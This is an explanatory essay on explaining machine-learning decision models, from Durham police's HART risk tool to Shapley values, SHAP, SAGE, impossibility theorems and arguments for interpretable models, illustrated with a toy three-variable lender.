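Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide what to do with people it had arrested. The force developed HART with researchers at the University of Cambridge, and they installed it in mid-2016, according to the university's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. HART classed suspects as high risk if it predicted a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if it predicted only a lesser offence, and low risk if it predicted none. Suspects at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

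The public knew a good deal about the forest. A master's thesis by Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), reports that it had 509 trees and was trained on about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 variables. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports that 29 concerned offending history and that none of the 34 recorded ethnic background. The other five were age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports and two variables based on the suspect's postcode.

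One of the postcode variables was the first part of the postcode, with 25 common values. The other was a code for the typical social characteristics of the area, with 28, and came from Mosaic, a commercial product of the credit reference company Experian. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* lists Mosaic categories such as "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". The model therefore left out ethnicity, but one of its inputs partly described it. The BBC's *Police warned about using algorithms to decide who's locked up* reported that the civil rights group Liberty had told members of Parliament that predictions based on where people live could be discriminatory.

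HART's developers had themselves raised a related worry, that if the police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they will arrest more people there, and those arrests will become training data for the next version. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* quotes their warning of "an ever-deepening cycle of increased police attention". An importance score could not have revealed such a cycle, because more arrests in a postcode make the postcode a better predictor of arrest and raise its score, whether the cause is more crime or more policing.

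The developers answered their critics by arguing that a forest's risk level comes from "the combination of variables, and not the variable in isolation", as quoted in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018). In evidence to Parliament, they maintained that a postcode alone had "no direct impact", according to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. This is a weak defence, because a variable that works only in combination with others can still have a large influence. In the loan model, no variable determines the decision by itself, yet shuffling any one of them reverses a quarter of the decisions.

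Importance scores for the two postcode variables would have been more relevant to the dispute. Urwin's thesis lists all 34 variables and has partial dependence plots for two of them, the suspect's age at arrest and at first offence, but its lists of figures and tables include no importance scores. It also charts the averages of many variables for the three risk groups, and the postcodes of people in the high-risk group. These charts show who received a high-risk forecast but don't explain the forecasts. If people from one town had longer criminal records, that town would appear often in the postcode chart even if the forest didn't use postcodes.

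In April 2017, Oswald and Urwin told a parliamentary committee that a public body should at least be able to explain "the impact that each factor has on the final score or outcome". In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), Oswald, Grace and colleagues, including Urwin, considered whether the forest itself could be published. It contained more than 4.2 million decision points, while a list of its 34 variable importance scores would have fit on one page. They thought that releasing the decision points was possible, but that anyone would need "a huge amount of time and effort" to understand them.

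The police would have had to choose carefully how to measure importance. Impurity importance would probably have exaggerated the importance of both postcode variables, because they had so many categories. Shuffling them one at a time could have understated it, because they contained much of the same information, so shuffling them together would have been better. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention a plan to remove one of the two from a later version. Accuracy might well have stayed the same, but the original forest could still have relied heavily on postcodes, and the new one could still have used the remaining postcode variable.

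Even good importance scores would have been averages over many cases, so they could not have shown which variables decided one person's forecast. Urwin describes a 22-year-old man from a test on old records. Of the forest's 509 trees, 248 voted for high risk, 242 for moderate and 19 for low. Police recorded no further arrests of him in the follow-up period. If four trees had switched from high to moderate, the forecast would have been moderate, which in live use could have spared a suspect like him from prosecution. A variable that made almost no difference to the forest's overall accuracy could have changed those four votes.

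On 14,882 custody events from 2013, HART's forecasts were correct in 62.8% of cases, down from an estimated 68.5% when researchers built it. Among people who went on to commit serious offences, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 52.7%. HART seems to have done worse in live use. Fair Trials, which campaigns against such tools, cites an accuracy of 53.8% and compares it to flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair because HART had three categories, but always predicting "moderate" would have been right for about 49% of HART's training cases. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reported preliminary results in which HART was slightly more accurate than custody sergeants.

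Durham used HART to make 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, according to figures that Fair Trials obtained under freedom of information law. The force then stopped using the tool, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. When Fair Trials published the figures, Durham had not released how many people it had prosecuted or sent to Checkpoint after an assessment.

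## Shapley values as shares of importance, since 2014

Importance scores for separate variables rarely add up to the variables' combined importance. In the example of the three-variable lender, the variables together account for 50 points of accuracy, since someone who knew nothing about the applicants would guess right half the time, but their shuffling scores add up to 75. According to *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020), when inputs are independent, first-order Sobol′ indices add up to at most 1 and total indices add up to at least 1.

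This happens because variables interact, and such scores either leave out their joint effects or count them more than once. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, that of dividing a team's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part.

### The formula and its axioms

To apply Shapley's solution to a model, the analyst first chooses a value function, v, which gives a number to every set of variables. The number could be the share of the variance in decisions that those variables explain. The variables then join one at a time, in every possible order, and each one's score is the average of what it adds when it joins:

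score of X = average over all orders of [v(variables before X, and X) − v(variables before X)]

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- *efficiency*: the scores add up to the value of all the variables together;
- *symmetry*: two variables that add the same amount to every set get the same score;
- *dummy*: a variable that adds nothing to any set gets zero;
- *additivity*: if the analyst adds two value functions together, the scores add up too.

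The properties determine how to divide the value function v but leave the choice of v open. Different value functions give different scores for the same model, and each set of scores is the only one that satisfies the properties for its v. Most disputes about Shapley values are about which v to use.

### Dividing the variance

In 2014, Art Owen proposed defining v as the variance explained by a set of variables. Other researchers later named the resulting scores Shapley effects. According to *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016), statisticians had been dividing the explained variance of linear regressions in the same way since at least 1980.

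In the loan model, the job alone explains 25% of the variance, as do savings, and the move alone explains nothing. Any two variables together explain 50%, and all three explain everything. The six orders give these contributions:

| Order of joining | Steady job | Savings | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings, move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Job, move, savings | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Savings, job, move | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
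| Savings, move, job | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move, job, savings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Move, savings, job | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Owen proved a shortcut for independent inputs. A variable's Shapley effect is its own term in the variance decomposition plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. The job accounts for a quarter of the variance on its own, and half of its interaction with the move adds another eighth. A Shapley effect therefore lies between the variable's first-order index and its total index.

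Shapley effects also remain shares of a whole when inputs are dependent. In the population where 80% of applicants have either both a job and savings or neither, the first-order indices added up to 1.28, but the Shapley effects are 46% for the job, 46% for savings and 8% for the move. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, which named the scores, found that first-order and total effects can mislead with dependent inputs, even when used together.

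A variable can receive a Shapley share even if the model doesn't use it. Owen and Prieur give the example of a model that returns its first input and ignores a second, correlated one. If the correlation is ρ, the ignored input gets a share of ρ²/2, which is 32% for a correlation of 0.8.

### Dividing one prediction

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used Shapley values to explain single predictions. Their method, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides it among the variables. The value of a set of variables is the model's expected output when only those variables are known for that person. Lundberg and Lee showed that several existing explanation methods had the same additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to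 the prediction, missing inputs must get a score of zero, and a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes more.

The applicant in row 7 of the loan table has a steady job and no savings, and moved recently. The lender refuses the loan, so the output is 0, which is 0.5 below the average decision. SHAP divides this difference of −0.5 among the three features, giving the job +1/8, the lack of savings −3/8 and the move −1/4.

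The job's +1/8 is odd, because a job can't alter the decision for a recent mover. In three of the six orders, the job is added before the move, when the calculation still includes settled applicants in its average. A job matters for them, so it raises the expected approval rate by 0.25. In the other three orders the move is already known and the job adds nothing, so the average over all six is 1/8. The lender would have made the same decision without the job, though the applicant might conclude from the +1/8 that it had helped a little.

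To turn SHAP into a model-centric explanation, analysts usually average the absolute values of its scores over many people. The job's absolute score is 3/8 for settled applicants and 1/8 for movers, which averages 0.25, and savings have the reverse pattern. The move's absolute score is 1/4 for applicants with exactly one of the two assets and 0 for everyone else, which averages 0.125.

| Score | Steady job | Savings | Recent move | Sum |
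|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol′ index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol′ index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Averaging the sizes of the scores loses the property that made Shapley values attractive. Each applicant's signed scores add up to +0.5 or −0.5, but the averages add up to 0.625, which doesn't correspond to any meaningful total. The ranking also hides the direction of each effect and the difference between movers and settled applicants. A chart of every applicant's signed scores would show both.

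Exact calculation is slow for models with many variables, since thirty variables form more than a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for a sample of sets. A later version, TreeSHAP, is much faster because it uses the structure of decision trees.

### Dividing predictive performance

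Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, called the averaging of absolute SHAP values a heuristic and proposed SAGE, which produces a general score directly. In SAGE, the value of a set of variables is the amount by which they reduce the model's error, compared with always giving the average prediction. The scores add up to the model's whole improvement over that baseline. The procedure is as follows:

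1. Draw a random case with a known outcome, and put the variables in a random order.
2. Start with the average prediction and record its error.
3. Reveal the next variable. Fill in the hidden ones with values from other records, run the model on several such versions and average the outputs.
4. Credit the variable with the reduction in error, which may be negative.
5. Continue until every variable is revealed, then repeat with new cases and average the credits.

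If SAGE uses the lender's own decisions as the outcomes and the squared difference as the error, it divides the same variance as Shapley effects do and gives the same shares. With real repayments as the outcomes, it instead measures how much each variable helps the model predict accurately, as shuffling does.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets. They retrained models on thousands of random sets of variables and checked whether the sum of a set's scores predicted how well the retrained model performed. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for shuffling. On German credit data, it was 0.957 for both, but only 0.26 for a method that removes one variable at a time and retrains. SAGE therefore had almost no advantage on these two datasets over shuffling, which is simpler. SAGE also helped find faults. When the researchers shifted the month by one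 in the marketing data, the score for that variable dropped sharply.

The variables with the highest Shapley values are not necessarily the best ones to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which satisfying the axioms does not make Shapley values suitable for choosing a set of variables.

### What to do with absent variables

All these methods depend on estimating what a model would output without some of its inputs, but most models can't run with missing inputs. The two common ways to fill them in can produce different scores.

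Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else, in a population where half the people have both a job and savings and the rest have neither. To explain an approval, SHAP needs the expected output when only the applicant's savings are known. The observational version fills in the job from people who also have savings. They all have jobs, so learning about the savings raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. SHAP then gives 1/4 to the job and 1/4 to savings, even though the lender never looks at savings. The interventional version fills in the job from the whole population, whatever the applicant's savings. Learning about savings then doesn't change the expected output, and the job gets the full 1/2.

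Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the observational way. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating variables as independent, which amounts to the interventional way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional way is right and that SHAP's definition was therefore wrong, using an example equivalent to the job-only lender. Their main point is that a model's inputs cause its output, however the real-world facts behind those inputs affect one another. To find an input's effect, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they usually are. They warned that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better observational estimates were making it worse.

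*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) took a middle position, arguing that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the variables it uses, while observational scores are true to the data because they spread credit over variables that carry the same information.

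They tested this on two tasks. First, they trained a linear model on Lending Club loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's variables by each kind of score, and replaced the highest-ranked values with the average. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. But the test favoured that ranking, because for a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from replacing a value with its average. For the second task, they used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model relied on some genes and not on others correlated with them.

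An explanation of a lender's decisions should be true to the model, but observational scores can help an investigator look for proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 participants in an American health survey without using their body mass index as an input. The index still received credit in the observational scores because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. If the omitted variable were ethnicity and the inputs included postcodes, a similar result would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the model had used ethnicity.

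A published ranking should at least state which version of Shapley values it uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a variable that never changes the prediction.

### Objections to the shares

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues called the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Interventional scores, like shuffling scores, depend on how the model treats impossible cases, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates.

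Observational scores avoid impossible cases but change when the data contain the same fact twice. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both a steady job and savings. Half of applicants have a steady job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated. For an approved applicant, the job and savings each score 3/8. Adding a second variable that always matches savings changes the scores to 5/12 for the job and 1/6 for each savings variable. The job now looks more important than both savings variables combined, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Two auditors could report different results for the same model because they had listed different variables.

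Chen and colleagues replied that having two versions is not a fatal flaw, since each is meaningful for its own purpose. This addresses the choice between them, but an analyst who has good reasons to pick the interventional version must still run the model on impossible cases. Frye and others proposed using causal knowledge to restrict the order in which variables join, so that causes join before their effects. A redundant effect then gets no credit, but the scores depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several variables together requires causal context.

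Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, which game theorists have described as "mathematically convenient" rather than obviously fair. In one of their examples, a model multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Every variable gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one is far larger than the others. Their objection is strongest for models with interactions, where there may be no natural way to divide the credit. The axioms require an equal split of the interaction between job and move, but nothing about the lender makes an equal split more accurate than an unequal one.

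Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a variable relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. They found models in which irrelevant variables have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones have values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extended the result to yes/no models with any number of variables, showing that an irrelevant variable can outrank a relevant one.

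The loan model has both kinds of mismatch. For the applicant in row 7, the lack of savings and the recent move form the only irreducible set that guarantees refusal, so the job is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is +1/8. The applicant in row 8 has a job, savings and a recent move. Savings and the move together guarantee approval, so the move is relevant, but its SHAP value is 0.

Zero is arguably a sensible score for the move in row 8, since the lender would have approved this applicant even without it. The job's score in row 7 is also defensible as part of a comparison with the average applicant, who might not have moved. But few refused applicants would understand the score that way, and SHAP is unsuitable for finding out which facts settled the decision.

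*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function with one based on such logical explanations. For example, a set of facts could have the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it does not. In row 7, savings and the move would then get 1/2 each, and the job would get 0. However, the analyst has to establish what guarantees a decision, which is as hard as checking an extracted rule.

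### What the impossibility theorems assume

A positive SHAP value does not mean that more of a variable would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a model of one variable whose score peaks at 2 when the variable equals 1. A person at the peak gets a SHAP value of +2, because the average score is 0, but any increase would lower their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2024. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

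- The scores are complete, so they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.
- The scores are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, then each variable's score depends only on its own function.
- The user wants to know how the output changes when one variable moves within a set distance of its value in a particular case.
- The variable can take values beyond that distance, and some of the comparison cases have such values.
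- The model could be any member of a rich family, which can follow whatever pattern the user is asking about near the case and a different, piecewise linear one further away. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The user has only the scores to go on.

Under these assumptions, no way of interpreting the importance scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, suppose two lenders assess an applicant who earns 30,000. Near that income, one lender's credit score rises with income and the other's falls. Changing how each model treats incomes far from 30,000 can give income any SHAP value, including the same value in both models. The applicant therefore can't tell from the SHAP value whether a small raise would help.

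The theorem shows that the guarantee fails in the worst case, but not how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary models. For one family of simple curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions. Methods that examine the model only near the case being explained could do better on simple tabular data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

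The theorem does not apply to linear models, or to the loan model, whose variables have only two values. It concerns questions about single cases, so it does not directly refute an averaged ranking that claims only to show which variables contribute most to the predictions. But it does rule out the common practice of reading such a ranking as advice on what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For the applicant earning 30,000, that means submitting the same file with slightly higher incomes, which is sensitivity analysis around a single case.

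### How often methods disagree

With so many definitions in use, two tools often give different explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, since the methods use different scales. They considered explanations to disagree when the top variables were different, the variables were in a different order or their contributions had opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

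Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest is the share of top variables common to two explanations, so two top-five lists that share three variables score 0.6. The researchers compared six methods, including SHAP, on four datasets and eight models, and found that disagreement was common across types of model and data. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

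The study covered explanations of single predictions, so it does not measure how often general rankings conflict. Disagreement between methods also does not prove that any of them is faulty. For the loan model, the first-order index ranks the move last and the total index ranks it equal first. Both rankings are correct because they answer different questions. The data scientists had trouble because they had no principled way to decide which question they were asking.

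SHAP can also give different explanations for the same case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes three sources of variation: the sets of variables the program samples, the records it uses to fill in absent values (the background data), and randomness in training the model. More sampling reduces variation from the first source, but choosing different records changes the quantity being estimated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data.

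*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes consistency requirements for explanations, including that variables should get matching scores as they become copies of each other. It proves that exact Shapley explanations can violate this requirement. Whether that is a fault depends on the explanation's purpose. For the lender that considers only jobs, a method that gave savings equal credit would meet the requirement but misdescribe the model.

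Some researchers now show the disagreements to users instead of trying to remove them. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that places two versions of SHAP and another scoring method, LIME, next to rules extracted from the same random forest. It divides each variable into ranges and shows the average score in each, so a user can see, for instance, whether a range that appears in many rules has little effect according to the scores. For both a German credit dataset and weather data, the display revealed conflicts that a single method would have hidden. Some conflicts may come from the display, because it counts how many rules mention a range, not how many people those rules apply to. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for identifying influential variables and for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one with no background in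 explanation methods had more trouble connecting the rules to the scores.

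## The claim that these explanations are incomplete by definition

Edwards and Veale give their reason for calling general accounts of a model's logic incomplete in half a sentence: otherwise "you could use them instead of the complex model". Rudin makes the same argument more bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A complete account gives the same output as the model for every possible input.
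2. Anything that does so could replace the model.
3. Nothing short enough for people to understand could replace the model.
4. Therefore, no account that people can understand is complete.

The first two steps are true by definition. The third is an unstated assumption, and it is false for the three-variable lender. The lender's exact four-leaf tree is readable and could replace the model. Rudin allows for this exception, adding in brackets that the original model would then be interpretable. But a neural network could learn the lender's rule perfectly and store it in thousands of weights. Nobody could read the network, but a short and complete account of its decisions would still exist, and exact extraction might find it.

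Logic alone therefore shows only that if a model has a complete and readable account, its owner could use that account in place of the model. Whether such an account exists depends on how complicated the model's behaviour is and how much people are willing to read.

### Counting models and summaries

Three yes/no variables have eight possible combinations of values. A model either approves or refuses each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. With twenty variables there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the number of possible models is 2 to the power 1,048,576, which has more than 300,000 digits.

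Suppose a lender with twenty yes/no variables publishes an importance score from 000 to 999 for each. There are 1,000²⁰ possible lists of scores, or about 2¹⁹⁹, so a list contains about 200 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Identifying one model among all possible models takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each combination of the variables' values. There are far more models than lists, so most models must share a list. On average, each list would correspond to more than 2 to the power 1,048,000 models.

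The same count applies to rules, charts and prose. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits. A complete account of an arbitrary model would fill about 44 such pages for twenty variables and about 45,000 for thirty. For most of the possible models with twenty variables, even a summary that is right in only 95% of the rows needs about 71% as many bits as a complete one.

However, nearly all the models in this count are random tables that no lender would use. Models learned from data are much more regular. The three-question tree in ReasonX imitated a far larger model well, whereas a tree that small would do little better than a coin toss on a typical random table. Some models even have a complete account of exactly the length in question. For example, twenty three-digit numbers fully describe a model that adds up points for twenty variables and approves everyone above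 a known cut-off. The count proves that most conceivable models have no short and complete account, but not that a particular lender's model lacks one.

### Lenders with identical scores

With three variables, a complete description of the model can be short, since a lender could number the 256 possible models and publish the number of the one it uses. Importance scores are still incomplete, because they measure the size of effects, and different models can have effects of the same size.

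We can compare the original lender with two others. The two-of-three lender approves anyone with at least two of a steady job, savings and a settled address. The reversed lender swaps the original's two tests, so it checks settled applicants for savings and recent movers for a steady job.

| Lender | Shuffling scores: job, savings, move | Total Sobol′ indices | First-order indices | Decisions that differ from the original's |
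|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25, 25, 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | none |
| Two-of-three | 25, 25, 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% |
| Reversed | 25, 25, 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 50% |

Like shuffling scores, total indices don't separate the original lender from the two-of-three lender. First-order indices do, because a move has an effect of its own only for the two-of-three lender. But the reversed lender matches the original on all three measures, as well as on Shapley effects and partial dependence curves, yet makes a different decision for half of all applicants. Readers can tell these two lenders apart only if they see the direction of the interaction, which the tree or separate curves for movers and settled applicants would show.

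The scores narrow down the possibilities. Of the 256 models, 64 have shuffling scores of 25 for every variable. The total indices reduce these to 32 and the first-order indices to eight. Partial dependence curves, which show that a job and savings help rather than hurt, leave only the original and the reversed lender. Someone who had all these summaries would still have to guess whether a recent mover needs a job or savings.

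### When an explanation rules nothing out

With a complicated model, an explanation may not narrow the possibilities in any useful way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied this for explanations of single cases. Their current definition, from a revision of November 2026, works like this:

1. Start with all the models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth.
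2. Tell the user the model's output for one case, and cross out every model that gives a different output.
3. Give the user the explanation, and cross out every model for which it would be false.
4. Draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which step 3 has ruled out a combination of outputs that was still possible after step 2.

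By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can put each sampled case in a leaf that contains almost nothing else, so whatever the SHAP values are, they are consistent with any set of outputs on the sample. If the user knows that the tree has a depth of at most K, and therefore at most 2ᴷ leaves, the SHAP values do rule something out. Günther and colleagues found that gradients, which give the slope of the output at one point, are likewise uninformative unless there is a known limit on how fast the slope can change.

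Günther and colleagues begin with an informal conjecture that a model has useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. They prove a narrower result, because two kinds of explanation stay informative even for very complicated trees. One is the smallest change to a file that would reverse the decision, since every file that differs by less must get the same decision. The other is a rule without exceptions. In practice, programs search for a small change without a guarantee that it is the smallest, and Günther and colleagues show that this weaker version is uninformative for complicated models.

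The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so they also cover the most common general ranking, the average size of SHAP values over a set of applicants, which anyone could calculate from the separate explanations. The theorems concern what a user can rule out with certainty, so a ranking might still support a reasonable guess. They also suggest an easy improvement for a lender that publishes scores, which could add a true statement about how complicated its model is, for instance that it is a single tree with at most four questions in a row.

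### Replacing the model

Rudin concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that no summary is necessary. She rejects the assumption that these models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as income or number of past offences, she finds that complicated models and much simpler ones often do not differ significantly in accuracy.

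Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS derived it from the Broward County records used in the COMPAS dispute. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors but is no more accurate on these data, and its false positive and false negative rates are similar to the CORELS model's.

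CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute and proved that no other list scored better.

Short rules are also harder to apply wrongly. If each of 130 answers on a form has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, 73% of forms will contain at least one. The rules are open to challenge too, because anybody can see that the first one treats young men differently from young women and ask whether a court should allow that. But the three CORELS rules do not explain a defendant's COMPAS score, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many defendants.

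One example cannot show how often a simple model is good enough. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) studies this question using the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. It measures what fraction of all models of a given type belong to the set, and describes conditions under which one can prove that the set contains a simpler model before finding one.

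*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the fraction of good models is often large for data about people. Whether somebody is arrested or falls ill depends partly on chance, and this noise makes a model's performance on past cases a poorer guide to its performance on new ones. Analysts notice this when they test the model, and switch to a simpler type that does at least as well on new cases. A larger fraction of models of the simpler type are good, which raises the chance that an even simpler one will perform well enough. On 19 datasets, simpler types had larger fractions of good models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, a standard testing procedure chose shallower decision trees.

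This mechanism depends on noise, so it gives little reason to expect simple models to succeed where the inputs almost determine the answer, as in recognising an object in a photograph. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images, and proposes making parts of them interpretable. A simpler model may also still be far from readable, as with a tree that has 200 leaves instead of 2,000. Edwards and Veale expect systems with more variables to perform better and be harder to explain, but they give no figures. Rudin relies partly on her own projects, in which she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

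One of her proposals would produce better evidence by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Her stronger proposal is to forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Companies that earn money from secret models would resist either proposal, and she concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build. Still, a public points table, such as Germany now has for credit scores, shows the full calculation rather than a summary that omits parts of it.

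### Approximations with stated limits

Scientists often use incomplete accounts. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most engineering, although they fail for very small objects and where extreme precision matters. *Explaining Explanations in AI* compares simplified versions of decision models to such theories and quotes the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. On this view, the demand for completeness is misplaced. An approximation can give more information than an explanation of one decision, because people can use it to answer their own "what if" questions.

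Engineers can rely on Newtonian mechanics because they know where it breaks down. *Explaining Explanations in AI* therefore calls for the same knowledge of where a simplified explanation is accurate, where it fails, and where nobody has checked it. If the original lender adds "for applicants who have not moved in the past year" to the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady job", the rule is exactly right for everyone it covers. It no longer applies to half of the applicants, but stating that limit makes it more trustworthy.

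The limits of an approximation are harder to state for a learned model. Physicists can describe in a sentence the conditions under which Newton's laws fail, but a surrogate model may fail in many small regions with nothing obvious in common. *Explaining Explanations in AI* objects that researchers generally avoid testing their approximations and describing where they hold.

The usual fidelity figure doesn't fill this gap. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate to the model's outputs around that case. In one experiment, the surrogate agreed with the model fairly well on average across the whole neighbourhood, but markedly less well close to the case being explained. Most of the cases in the average were further away, where agreement was better. The paper recommends keeping the average but also checking the regions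 that matter for the explanation's purpose. For a general explanation, these would include groups of applicants who are likely to rely on it.

### Explaining one case instead

Edwards and Veale draw a different conclusion from incompleteness. With many variables, explaining everything at once "quickly becomes unwieldy", so they prefer to focus on one person's file, where the model may be much simpler. For example, a recent mover with a job but no savings needs to know only that savings would have secured the loan. That short, true statement is more useful to this applicant than any of the scores in the table of lenders.

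But Edwards and Veale's own illustration shows that zooming in on one decision can leave out something the applicant wants to know. They draw a model with two variables and two rejected applicants. One would be accepted if a single variable were higher. The other is in a small pocket of refusals and would be accepted after moving out of it in almost any direction. Edwards and Veale remark that this second applicant would probably wonder why the model had such pockets at all, which is a question about the whole model.

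Explanations of single cases also cannot show how a system treats groups. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady job, whether or not they have moved recently, but only one in five recent movers has savings. The original lender then approves 50% of settled applicants and 20% of recent movers. Each refused mover could receive the same correct explanation, that savings would have changed the decision, without learning that the approval rates differ. Edwards and Veale point out that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm from algorithms typically comes from how systems classify groups. They want regulators and civil society organisations to be able to review whole systems, which would require general information.

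### Whom the omissions affect

Even when the job rule's fidelity is 95%, all its errors concern recent movers. A summary can therefore have high overall fidelity while its omissions affect only a minority.

Edwards and Veale worried in 2017 that simplified explanations would be least reliable for the people most likely to want them. People who ask for an explanation often feel that the system has misjudged them, and they may be right because their circumstances are unusual. These "rare birds" are the first cases a simplified explanation leaves out. Edwards and Veale said they lacked empirical research on whether this happens.

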